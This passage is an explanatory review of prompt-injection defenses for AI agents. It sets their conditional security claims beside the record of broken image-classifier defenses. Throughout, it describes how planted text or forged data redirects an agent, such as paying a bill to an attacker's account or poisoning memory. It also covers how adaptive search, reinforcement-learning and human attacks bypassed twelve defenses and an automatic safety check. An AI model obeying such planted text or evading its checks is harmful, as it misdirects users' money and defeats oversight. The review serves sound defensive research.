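# Conditional security claims for AI agent defenses and how their assumptions fail

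## What agent defenses claim and what the claims depend on

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser, a shell or a payment service. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, and any of them can plant text meant to make it act against the user's wishes, which is called prompt injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 41 papers proposing defenses up to October 2025, and more have followed. Many such papers report that attacks on the defended agent almost never succeed, and a few prove that attacks of a given kind cannot succeed. Both are conditional security claims, meaning that the defense stops a class of attackers if certain assumptions hold, whether or not the paper states them.

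### How an agent works and where an injection enters

An agent starts with a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents and write out its reasoning. The model then produces a tool call, a request to run one tool with given arguments. The software around the model runs the tool and appends the result to the context, the text the model uses to work out its next step. The loop repeats until the model has an answer for the user.

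*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a test task in which a user asks an assistant to pay the bill described in a file. It pairs this task with an attacker who wants as much money as possible sent to the attacker's own account. The assistant's first tool call reads the file and returns a payee, an account number and an amount. The second call makes the payment, with those values as arguments. Suppose an outsider can write part of what the assistant reads, such as a line in the file or the reference text on a recent incoming transfer.

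The outsider can get paid in two ways. The first is to plant an instruction to send money elsewhere, which the model may follow as if it came from the user. The second is to replace the account number on the bill, so that the assistant does what the user asked but pays the wrong person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, UC San Diego and other institutions, warns about the second route, in which even an agent that never obeys instructions found in data can pass hostile data into the arguments of a tool call.

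The first route exists because a language model has no formal means of telling instructions from data. Developers use separators to mark off the system prompt, the request and the contents of the file, but the model processes them all as a single sequence. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where text typed by a visitor ran as part of a query. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the solution to SQL injection does not work for language models. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser fix the structure of a query before the visitor's text goes in, but natural language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

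Long-term memory gives attackers more opportunities. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves a document during a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. In the bill example, the planted line could have arrived long before the bill did.

### Defenses inside the model and outside it

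Some defenses work on the model or on the text it reads. Prompting defenses wrap tool results in delimiters, or repeat the user's request after each result, and tell the model to ignore instructions found in data. Training defenses fine-tune the model to follow instructions in the part of its input that holds the user's request and ignore those in the part that holds data. Detectors scan incoming text, or signals inside the model, for signs of an injection. If they find any, they stop the run or remove the suspect passage.

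Other defenses leave the model as it is and constrain what it can do. Information-flow control labels data by how far the system trusts it or who may see it, carries the labels through the computation, and blocks actions that the labels forbid. Privilege rules set a policy for which tool calls the agent may make and with which arguments, and software checks each call against that policy. Isolation keeps untrusted text, such as the contents of a file, away from the component that plans. The planner sees the user's request, and a separate component handles the file.

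Narisetty and colleagues call the two groups in-band and out-of-band. *AgentSys* (2026) instead puts detectors in a separate family, between robust models and system-level control. There is good reason to count detectors as in-band, though, because a detector is usually a learned model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can write text that targets the detector as well as the agent. Out-of-band defenses typically rely on a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against the policy before it takes effect.

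The bill is a hard case for the second group. AgentDojo includes a simple isolation defense in which the model picks the tools it needs before it sees any untrusted data. This helps when the user's task only needs tools that read data and the attack needs one that sends something. In 17% of AgentDojo's original cases, however, the tools required for the user's task are also enough for the attack. Paying a bill has the same problem, since the user and the attacker both need the payment tool. A planner that has never seen the file can set the order of steps (read, then pay), but the account number still has to come from the file.

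### The general form of a claim

Most of these claims fit one template:

*If assumptions H₁, …, Hₖ hold, then for every attacker in class A, property P holds.*

Class A specifies what the attacker can do. In the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe as standard, the attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows how the defense works and can keep revising the planted text, but cannot modify the model's weights or the enforcement layer.

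Property P is whatever the defense protects, and papers differ on it more than a reader could tell from their headline numbers. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes four candidates: the agent pursues only authorized objectives, each action serves those objectives, commands come only from authenticated sources, and information respects privilege boundaries. A defense that secures one of these properties may not secure another. If the assistant pays a bill with a forged account number, it has taken no command from the outsider, so the property about sources holds, but the payment does not serve the user's objective.

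The assumptions H₁ to Hₖ are everything else that has to be true. For out-of-band defenses, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. If the defense uses information-flow control, the list also includes the labels and the mechanism that propagates them. These components form the trusted base, all of which must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

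Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, turn a claim of this form into a game of the kind cryptographers use. A set called ATK lists the attacker's powers, such as seeing the model, tampering with its training data or choosing the context it reads. A predicate φ takes the prompt, the context and the result, and comes out true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. The attacker wins when φ comes out false, trivial wins aside. Because an agent also makes mistakes when nobody interferes, the definition subtracts them. If the unattacked agent satisfies φ with probability at least p, the attacker's advantage is

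Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p),

and the agent is secure up to ε if no efficient attacker with the powers in ATK achieves an advantage above ε. For an assistant with p = 0.90, an attack that makes it botch 15% of bills has an advantage of 0.05.

Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement φ, since no algorithm can decide in general what is correct, useful and harmless. A working defense has to replace φ with a rule it can check, such as "the account is on the list of known payees". The security claim then depends on one more assumption, that the rule matches what the user wanted.

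### Proved claims and measured claims

*APPA* (2026), an information-flow system, is an example of a claim by proof. Its label checks hold by construction over the trusted base, whatever the model does. Such a claim covers attacks nobody has invented yet, which no test can do. But the guarantee doesn't apply if one of its assumptions is false. If someone labels the bill file as trusted when an outsider can edit it, the user may lose the money even though the theorem is still true. The theorem also doesn't help anyone estimate how likely that loss is.

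A measured claim is narrower because it covers only how often certain attacks succeeded, on certain tasks, against a certain model. Even within that scope, a result of zero successes can be weak evidence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tests an authorization gateway on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks per condition and finds no successes, but an attack that worked 14% of the time would still fail in all 20 cases about 5% of the time. The attacks also never succeeded against either model without a defense, which left the gateway little to improve. More cases would narrow the statistical uncertainty, but the estimate would still apply only to attacks like those in the sample, while a real attacker searches for one that works.

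The same figure can also come from very different mechanisms. In *The Same Zero*, Yin (2026) tested two pairs of defenses on a purpose-built testbed and recorded 0% attack success for both. In one pair, a gate refused any risky call that lacked a confirmation recorded by the platform. The model proposed the harmful call in about half the attacks, but no attack succeeded. In the other, a warning in the prompt led the model to leave the arguments of harmful calls mostly blank, and the agent also completed none of the 20 legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rates were 0.5% and 1.9%, a difference too small to rank the two with confidence (p = 0.056, two-sided). This result doesn't undermine Yin's narrower point that a reader who sees only the 0% cannot tell whether it depends on the platform's records or on how one model happens to behave.

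### The two metrics and the usual benchmark

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts or test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, whether or not it is under attack. Evaluations need both measures because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In *CT0* (2026), a guard made of fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 with no guard.

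Papers define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent solves the user's task without any adversarial side effects. *SecOPD* (2026) counts any case where the user's task succeeds, and notes that the attacker can succeed in the same case. If an assistant asked to pay a bill also pays the attacker, the case counts only under *SecOPD*'s definition.

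AgentDojo, the source of most such figures, simulates four environments: an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Each task is paired with every goal in the same environment, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases, and the four environments together give 629. Later versions are larger. *SecOPD* reports 949 cases for version 1.2.1, with all the growth in the workspace, which went from 240 cases to 560. A fork called *agentdojo inspect*, listed in the US government's data catalogue, probably explains part of that growth. It added workspace goals about mass data theft, which the original project then adopted. Two papers that report results "on AgentDojo" may therefore have used different sets of tests.

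Each environment has placeholders where an outsider's text would appear, such as the body of an email, and the attack fills them in. Ordinary code then checks the final state, such as whether money was moved, to decide whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goals as plain requests, which shows whether the agent could carry them out at all. An audit of Yin's banking runs found 11 attacks that the checking code had missed.

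AgentDojo is meant to be extended with attacks aimed at each new defense. *SecOPD* and *aiAuthZ* both run it with one stock attack, a message that presents the attacker's goal as an important task to do first. Used this way, AgentDojo is a static benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and attacks written before the defense existed.

### Where the assumptions enter the bill example

Six assumptions recur across the literature, and the bill touches all of them.

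| Assumption | What has to be true when the assistant pays the bill |
|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | The outsider uses wording like that in the test set and does not revise it after learning how the defense works. |
| Correct labels | The system marks the outsider's line as untrusted, including when the user pastes it into the chat. |
| Intact metadata | Data about the data, such as the sender's name on the bill or the description of the payment tool, are genuine. |
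| Right policy | The payment rule admits the supplier's account and excludes the outsider's. |
| Complete checking | Money can leave the account only through a call that the monitor inspects, with no script or second payment tool that goes around it. |
| Representative tasks | The test includes errands like this one, where the assistant must take the payee from a file it cannot fully trust. |

The assumptions of fixed attacks and representative tasks matter for measured claims but not for proofs, because a proof over all attackers in A needs no sample. The other four assumptions apply mainly to out-of-band defenses and are usually premises of the proofs about these defenses. Most out-of-band papers also report a benchmark score, which depends on all six assumptions.

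The assumptions also conflict with one another. A rule that forbids any untrusted value in a payment would keep the money safe but leave the bill unpaid, because the account number comes from the file. A defense that relaxes the rule must rely more on the labels or on a list of approved payees. A test set with few such tasks doesn't reveal this tradeoff, and Wang and colleagues find that existing benchmarks favor defenses that exclude information the agent reads during a task.

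Security claims can reasonably be conditional. Proofs in cryptography, for example, reduce a system's security to a named computational problem that specialists have studied at length, so users know what the guarantee depends on. Problems arise when conditions are unstated, untested or false in use. According to *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), most formulations of agent defenses assume without saying so that the tools themselves are trustworthy, although agents now load add-ons from open third-party collections. Narisetty and colleagues' main criticism of out-of-band defenses is that the threat model assumes the attacker knows the defense, but the headline figures come from attacks written without that knowledge. A condition can also be stated and hold in laboratory tests but fail in use, as when a developer forgets to label a data source and the software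 treats it as trusted by default.

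## The precedent: image-classifier defenses that were later broken

Research on image classifiers has a longer record of conditional security claims. In three studies between 2017 and 2020, researchers re-tested 32 published defenses and got past 30 of them, at least in part. The designers had usually reported good results against the attacks they tried, and many had published at leading conferences.

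### Adversarial examples and the norm-bounded attacker

An image classifier is a neural network that takes pixel values and returns a label such as "truck". In 2013 two research groups showed that an attacker can change an image too slightly for a person to notice and still get a wrong label. The altered image is an adversarial example. Attackers usually find one by following a gradient. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and the gradient of L with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which small changes raise the loss fastest. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

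xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here y is the true label, α is the step size, and Π pulls the image back within an allowed distance of the original.

Researchers define the attacker by that distance. They pick a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a bound ε, and the attacker may submit any image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, a common choice is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most papers also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and the defense. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly, but defend them because a precise bound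 makes a claim falsifiable and because a classifier that fails against this attacker will almost certainly fail against one with fewer restrictions.

### Ten detectors

The first large re-evaluation covered defenses that try to detect adversarial images and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. They tested each detector against up to three kinds of attacker: one who did not know it existed, one who knew its design and training method but not its parameters, and one who knew everything about it.

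Even the unaware attacker did well, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack than many of the original papers had. Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their designers believed. One had caught 99% of the images produced by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

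The fully informed attacker beat all ten detectors. For most of them, Carlini and Wagner wrote a new loss function that rewards fooling the classifier and the detector together, then ran the same kind of optimizer as before. By their count, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The hardest detector to beat runs the network many times with randomly disabled neurons and rejects images whose predictions vary. It seemed effective against their first tailored attack, catching 60% of the images, but a second loss function raised the attack's success rate to 98%. The second attack made larger pixel changes, which were still imperceptible on CIFAR-10.

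Some detectors relied on accidental features of the data. One used a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in the original dataset but which typical attacks changed. An attacker can remove the difference by leaving the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 there was no difference to detect. Detectors that used a second neural network were the least effective, since an attacker can fool the second network in the same way as the first.

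### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 most designers tested their defenses against iterative gradient attacks such as PGD, and a new group of defenses seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without proof at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by degrading the gradients these attacks rely on.

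A gradient attack needs an adversarial image within ε of the original and a gradient that leads to it. A defense can remove the gradient without removing the adversarial image. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to move in. A larger change, still within ε, pushes some pixels over a rounding threshold, and the classifier may mislabel the result. PGD never finds that image, and the designer records the failed attack as evidence of robustness.

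Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes and give a way round each. *Shattered gradients* come from operations like rounding, which have no useful derivative. The remedy is to run the real defense when computing the answer, but to replace the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a preprocessing step g changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing:

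∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. One ICLR defense, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers' own attack left the classifier with 50% accuracy. An attack using the approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 0% under the same bound on pixel changes.

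*Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that make random choices at test time, such as resizing the image by a random amount. The gradient for one random choice poorly predicts the gradient for another, so the attacker averages gradients over many random choices. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the resizing defense over many more random choices as computationally "impossible". Accuracy was 32.8% under the strongest attack they tried, and averaging reduced it to 0%.

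*Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur in defenses that first run a long loop of computation on the image, for instance to replace it with a similar image from a generative model. Over so many steps, the gradient shrinks toward zero or becomes extremely large. In principle, the attacker can search over a different variable z, using a function h whose outputs the loop g leaves unchanged. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can compute the gradient through h instead of the loop. In practice, this kind of defense was the hardest to break. Athalye and colleagues used the smooth-approximation method on two such defenses. It cut PixelDefend's accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%, but succeeded on only 45% of images against Defense-GAN.

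They defeated six of the seven completely and Defense-GAN partially, within the bounds that the original papers had set. The other two of the nine used adversarial training and held up, though one of them had made a weak claim, reporting only about 16% accuracy at half the usual bound. Because the sample included every qualifying paper at one conference, seven out of nine is the closest this history comes to a failure rate.

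### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Designers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which are built against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defenses with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses from the three main machine-learning conferences, choosing for variety. They reported their results on every one and got past all thirteen. Because the sample was chosen for variety, it doesn't estimate a failure rate, but it shows that having run an adaptive test was not enough to establish that a defense worked.

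The most common fault was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known tools.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately makes gradients unreliable. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so even tiny changes to the image can make the loss jump. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image. Adversarial training alone does far better, so adding k-Winners-Take-All weakened the classifier.

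Another defense was a detector based on the assumption that adversarial images react to random noise differently from ordinary ones. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues slightly altered an image so that its internal scores matched those of an ordinary image from a different class. The detector relies on those scores, so matching them left nothing unusual to detect. The detector caught none of the images produced by the final version of the attack, which also accounted for the noise.

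Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses. One group did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy worked on every defense. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking language models to break image defenses on their own. The agent that did best on simplified, homework-style defenses broke 75% of them but only 13% of the defenses in researchers' real code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have become much more capable since those results from March 2025, so the need for a human expert is probably shrinking.

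### The misuse of a checklist

Athalye and colleagues had also listed five signs that a defense is spoiling gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attackers without access to the model do better than attackers with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still sometimes fail.
- Random search finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger bound does not bring more successes.

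None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working properly. For example, an attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't. The thermometer encoding paper reported the opposite for its defense combined with adversarial training. Accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% on adversarial images made against a different network.

If one of the five signs appears, something is probably wrong with the evaluation, but a defense can spoil gradients without showing any of them, as Athalye and colleagues warned. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight papers that nevertheless used the list as a pass-or-fail test. They give a counterexample, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs.

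Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and allowed changes of up to 4/255. Adding the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than with ordinary adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues had used the same averaging method four years earlier. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding it to the list, and note that even the longer list may miss cases.

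Carlini and colleagues published a fuller checklist in 2019, which they begin by telling readers not to follow mindlessly. They describe its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expected some worthless defenses to satisfy every item and knew of one defense, among the strongest, that didn't satisfy them all.

### Adversarial training

That strong defense was the one that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had proposed. They trained a network with weights θ to solve

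min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change δ that increases the network's loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. At each training step, the network learns from new adversarial images that PGD builds against the current weights. A network trained on a fixed collection of attacks, like several of the 2017 detectors, learns to handle only those attacks.

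Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Athalye and colleagues tried to lower that figure and got 47%. Mądry and colleagues also gave a reason to expect the figure to hold. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it ended at very similar loss values every time. They conjectured that other gradient attacks would do little better, though they acknowledged that an image with much higher loss could exist where gradient attacks would not find it.

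The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong. Thermometer encoding also used adversarial training, but with its own weak attack, and its reported 80% accuracy under attack fell to 30% when a better attack was used.

Adversarial training is still the main empirical defense. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 bound on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with a standard set of four attacks. Accuracy under attack has risen with larger networks and more data, and work summarized in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) puts the plateau near 90%, partly because some altered images fool people too. However, the robustness claims still depend on the norm. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training does not carry over from one type of change to another,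 scales poorly with model size and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest such guarantee for a method that works with any classifier f. To classify an image x, the method makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. Call the resulting classifier g. With two classes, suppose that f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then g returns A for every image whose ℓ₂ distance from x is less than

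R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker within this radius could change one value by 163 steps out of 255, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each.

The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. If the attacker moves the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. The most harmful f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and for that f the probability of class A after the move is

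Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

With the same numbers, a move of 0.4 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.68, so A still wins. A move of 0.64 lowers it to one half, and a larger move may change g's answer. The argument holds regardless of how f works. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. In practice they estimate p by sampling, so each certificate has a small probability of error, which they choose.

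The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, their best classifier for radius 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly without an attack and was certifiably correct on 49%. For radius 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%.

The theorem is true, but it covers only changes that are small in one norm, and a real attacker may not stay within that limit. For instance, shifting an image's hue and saturation can produce a large ℓ₂ change while a person still recognizes the object. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work that used such shifts to cut ordinary classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

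*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploited this gap to attack the certificates themselves. The attack allows large changes but penalizes roughness and shifts in color, so the result looks like a natural image with slightly different shading. It also searches for an image deep inside the region of a wrong class, where the classifier labels noisy copies consistently. The classifier then returns the wrong label with a valid certificate. On CIFAR-10 with noise level σ = 0.5, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for ordinary images, so an operator who placed more trust in larger radii would have trusted the attacked images more. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the attacked images had a smaller average radius than ordinary ones, 0.38 compared with 0.61.

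They found a similar weakness in a certified defense against ℓ∞ changes. At the 8/255 setting, nine small models certified wrong labels for an average of about 33% of attacked images and correct labels for about 28% of ordinary images.

None of this contradicts the proof. The certificate for an attacked image guarantees only that nearby images get the same label, and they do, although the label is wrong. Under the rule Carlini and colleagues set out in 2019, an attack that exceeds a defense's stated bound is useful research but does not break the defense. The three re-evaluations stayed within the stated bounds and showed that the claims were false. Ghiasi and colleagues did not disprove the claim, but they showed that it gives little protection to a user whose attacker ignores the bound.

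### What carries over to agents

Among the image defenses, detectors are the most direct precedent for agent defenses. Injection detectors and models fine-tuned to ignore injections can fail as the image defenses did, for example by recognizing accidental features of the attacks in their training data. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve language-model defenses. They argue that testing in this field is worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago, because researchers mostly reuse fixed sets of malicious prompts or run generic attacks on small budgets.

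The norm bound has no agreed counterpart in text. An image attacker has to keep the picture looking the same, but the outsider who plants a line in a bill can write anything, especially if no person will read the file. Malware is a closer comparison because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker disguising a malicious program can make changes of any size as long as the program still works. Without a bound, an agent defense has no obvious equivalent of the radius R, and two papers on prompt injection may cover quite different attackers.

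On images, an algorithm that needs little compute beats any human attacker. Gradients are a poor guide for attacks on text, because text is made of discrete tokens and a small change of wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a suffix of 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. A failed gradient attack is therefore even weaker evidence of security for an agent than it was for an image classifier.

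Many out-of-band defenses are not classifiers. A reference monitor that refuses payments to unlisted accounts has no gradient to hide, and an attacker cannot add an account to the list by changing the wording of an input. The breaks of 2017 to 2020 are therefore weak evidence about such a defense. Randomized smoothing is a better precedent because its proof is also sound but depends on a condition about the world. A label check passes a payment based on a wrongly trusted file, much as the smoothed classifier issued certificates for mislabeled images. But while the defender of an image classifier cannot make attackers keep their changes small, the operator of an agent largely controls labels, payment rules and access to tools, and so can help make the conditions true.

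## Testing against attacks that do not adapt

The headline figure from a static benchmark is the mean of s(a) over D, where D is the benchmark's collection of attacks and s(a) is the share of cases in which attack a succeeds. An attacker who can choose the wording cares about the largest s(a) over all possible texts, including those outside D. The two figures are close only if future attackers write roughly what the benchmark's designers wrote. Papers that use AgentDojo often run a single stock message. According to Narisetty and colleagues, these benchmarks measured resistance to a known set of attacks, but readers took the results as a measure of resistance to attackers.

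Defenses inside the model or the prompt depend on this assumption most. A warning in the prompt, a fine-tuned model and an injection detector all work by making a neural network likely to respond to certain texts in a certain way. Researchers can't derive that likelihood from the design, so they estimate it by testing sample texts, and the estimate applies only to similar texts. By contrast, rephrasing an attack doesn't change what a fixed payment rule does, though the rule itself may be wrong. Some out-of-band systems use a language model to judge a step, and they also depend on the assumption at that step.

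Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain one attack repeated many times. Running more tests doesn't necessarily help either. According to Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Anthropic commissioned a test of a mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, that replaces permission prompts with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then wrote an attack for that product that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The 720 runs were good evidence about those 72 scenarios but weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

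### The adaptive loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most successful attacks on language models as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each one by running it against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method that generates the next batch. In the bill example, the outsider would write several versions of the planted line, run a copy of the assistant on each, and build on the versions that came closest to making the assistant pay.

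The score has to reward partial progress. If the attacker learns only whether the money moved, every early attempt looks equally bad and the search is close to random. But such a score can also mislead. One automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a target phrase many times. This exploited a known habit of language models and revealed nothing about the defense under attack. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

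They built four versions of the loop:

- The *gradient* attack adjusts tokens using the model's internal gradients. They used it against only one defense, because such attacks are still unreliable on text.
- The *reinforcement-learning* attack has a language model try a text, read the response and score, and try again for five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions per case, and training shifts the attacking model toward whatever scored well.
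- The *search* attack keeps a pool of candidates. One language model rewrites them and another rates the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries to the defended agent per scenario.
- The *human* attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of attacker access: the model's weights and gradients, its output probabilities, or only its final output. When the search attack faced a detector, it also received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The human participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls but did not know which defenses, if any, were running. All the attackers had large computing budgets, because the researchers were testing whether each defense could be broken at all, not how many resources that would take.

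### Twelve defenses, re-tested

The twelve defenses fall into four families. Three change the prompt: Spotlighting marks off text with delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimized against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

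Eight of the twelve defenses have results from the search attack on AgentDojo, using 80 cases from its Slack, travel and workspace environments. The table compares these results with those from AgentDojo's stock attack message.

| Defense | Family | Stock attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% |
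| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, design unknown to attacker | Secret | 23% | 76% |
| MELON, design known to attacker | Secret | 23% | 95% |

The agent is Gemini 2.5 Pro except in three rows. Meta SecAlign is itself a model, and its designers reported the 2% figure. The two MELON rows use Llama 3.3 70B, whose undefended rates were 35% and 100%.

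The other four defenses did no better on their own benchmarks. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful output. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attack reached 96% against RPO. StruQ and Data Sentinel failed in every case tested.

Most of the original papers reported attack success near zero. In the stock-attack column, some low scores seem to be due more to the choice of model than to the defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting and Model Armor barely improved on having no defense, even against the stock message. That message never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so every defense tested on that model also scored 0%. Adaptive search succeeded against the undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases.

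The defenses also did best on GPT-5 Mini. Search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor, down from 75%. However, each figure comes from a single search run per case, and runs varied a lot. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the rates, but they did not test this.

The number of queries an attack needs is another measure of what a defense adds. Where the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries with no defense, 14 with either of the prompt defenses, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard also caused one of the largest drops in the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 74% to 39%.

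Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In those scenarios, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan did not contain. Breaking all twelve tested defenses is therefore strong evidence about in-band defenses but almost none about planners and reference monitors.

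### Defenses that rely on a secret

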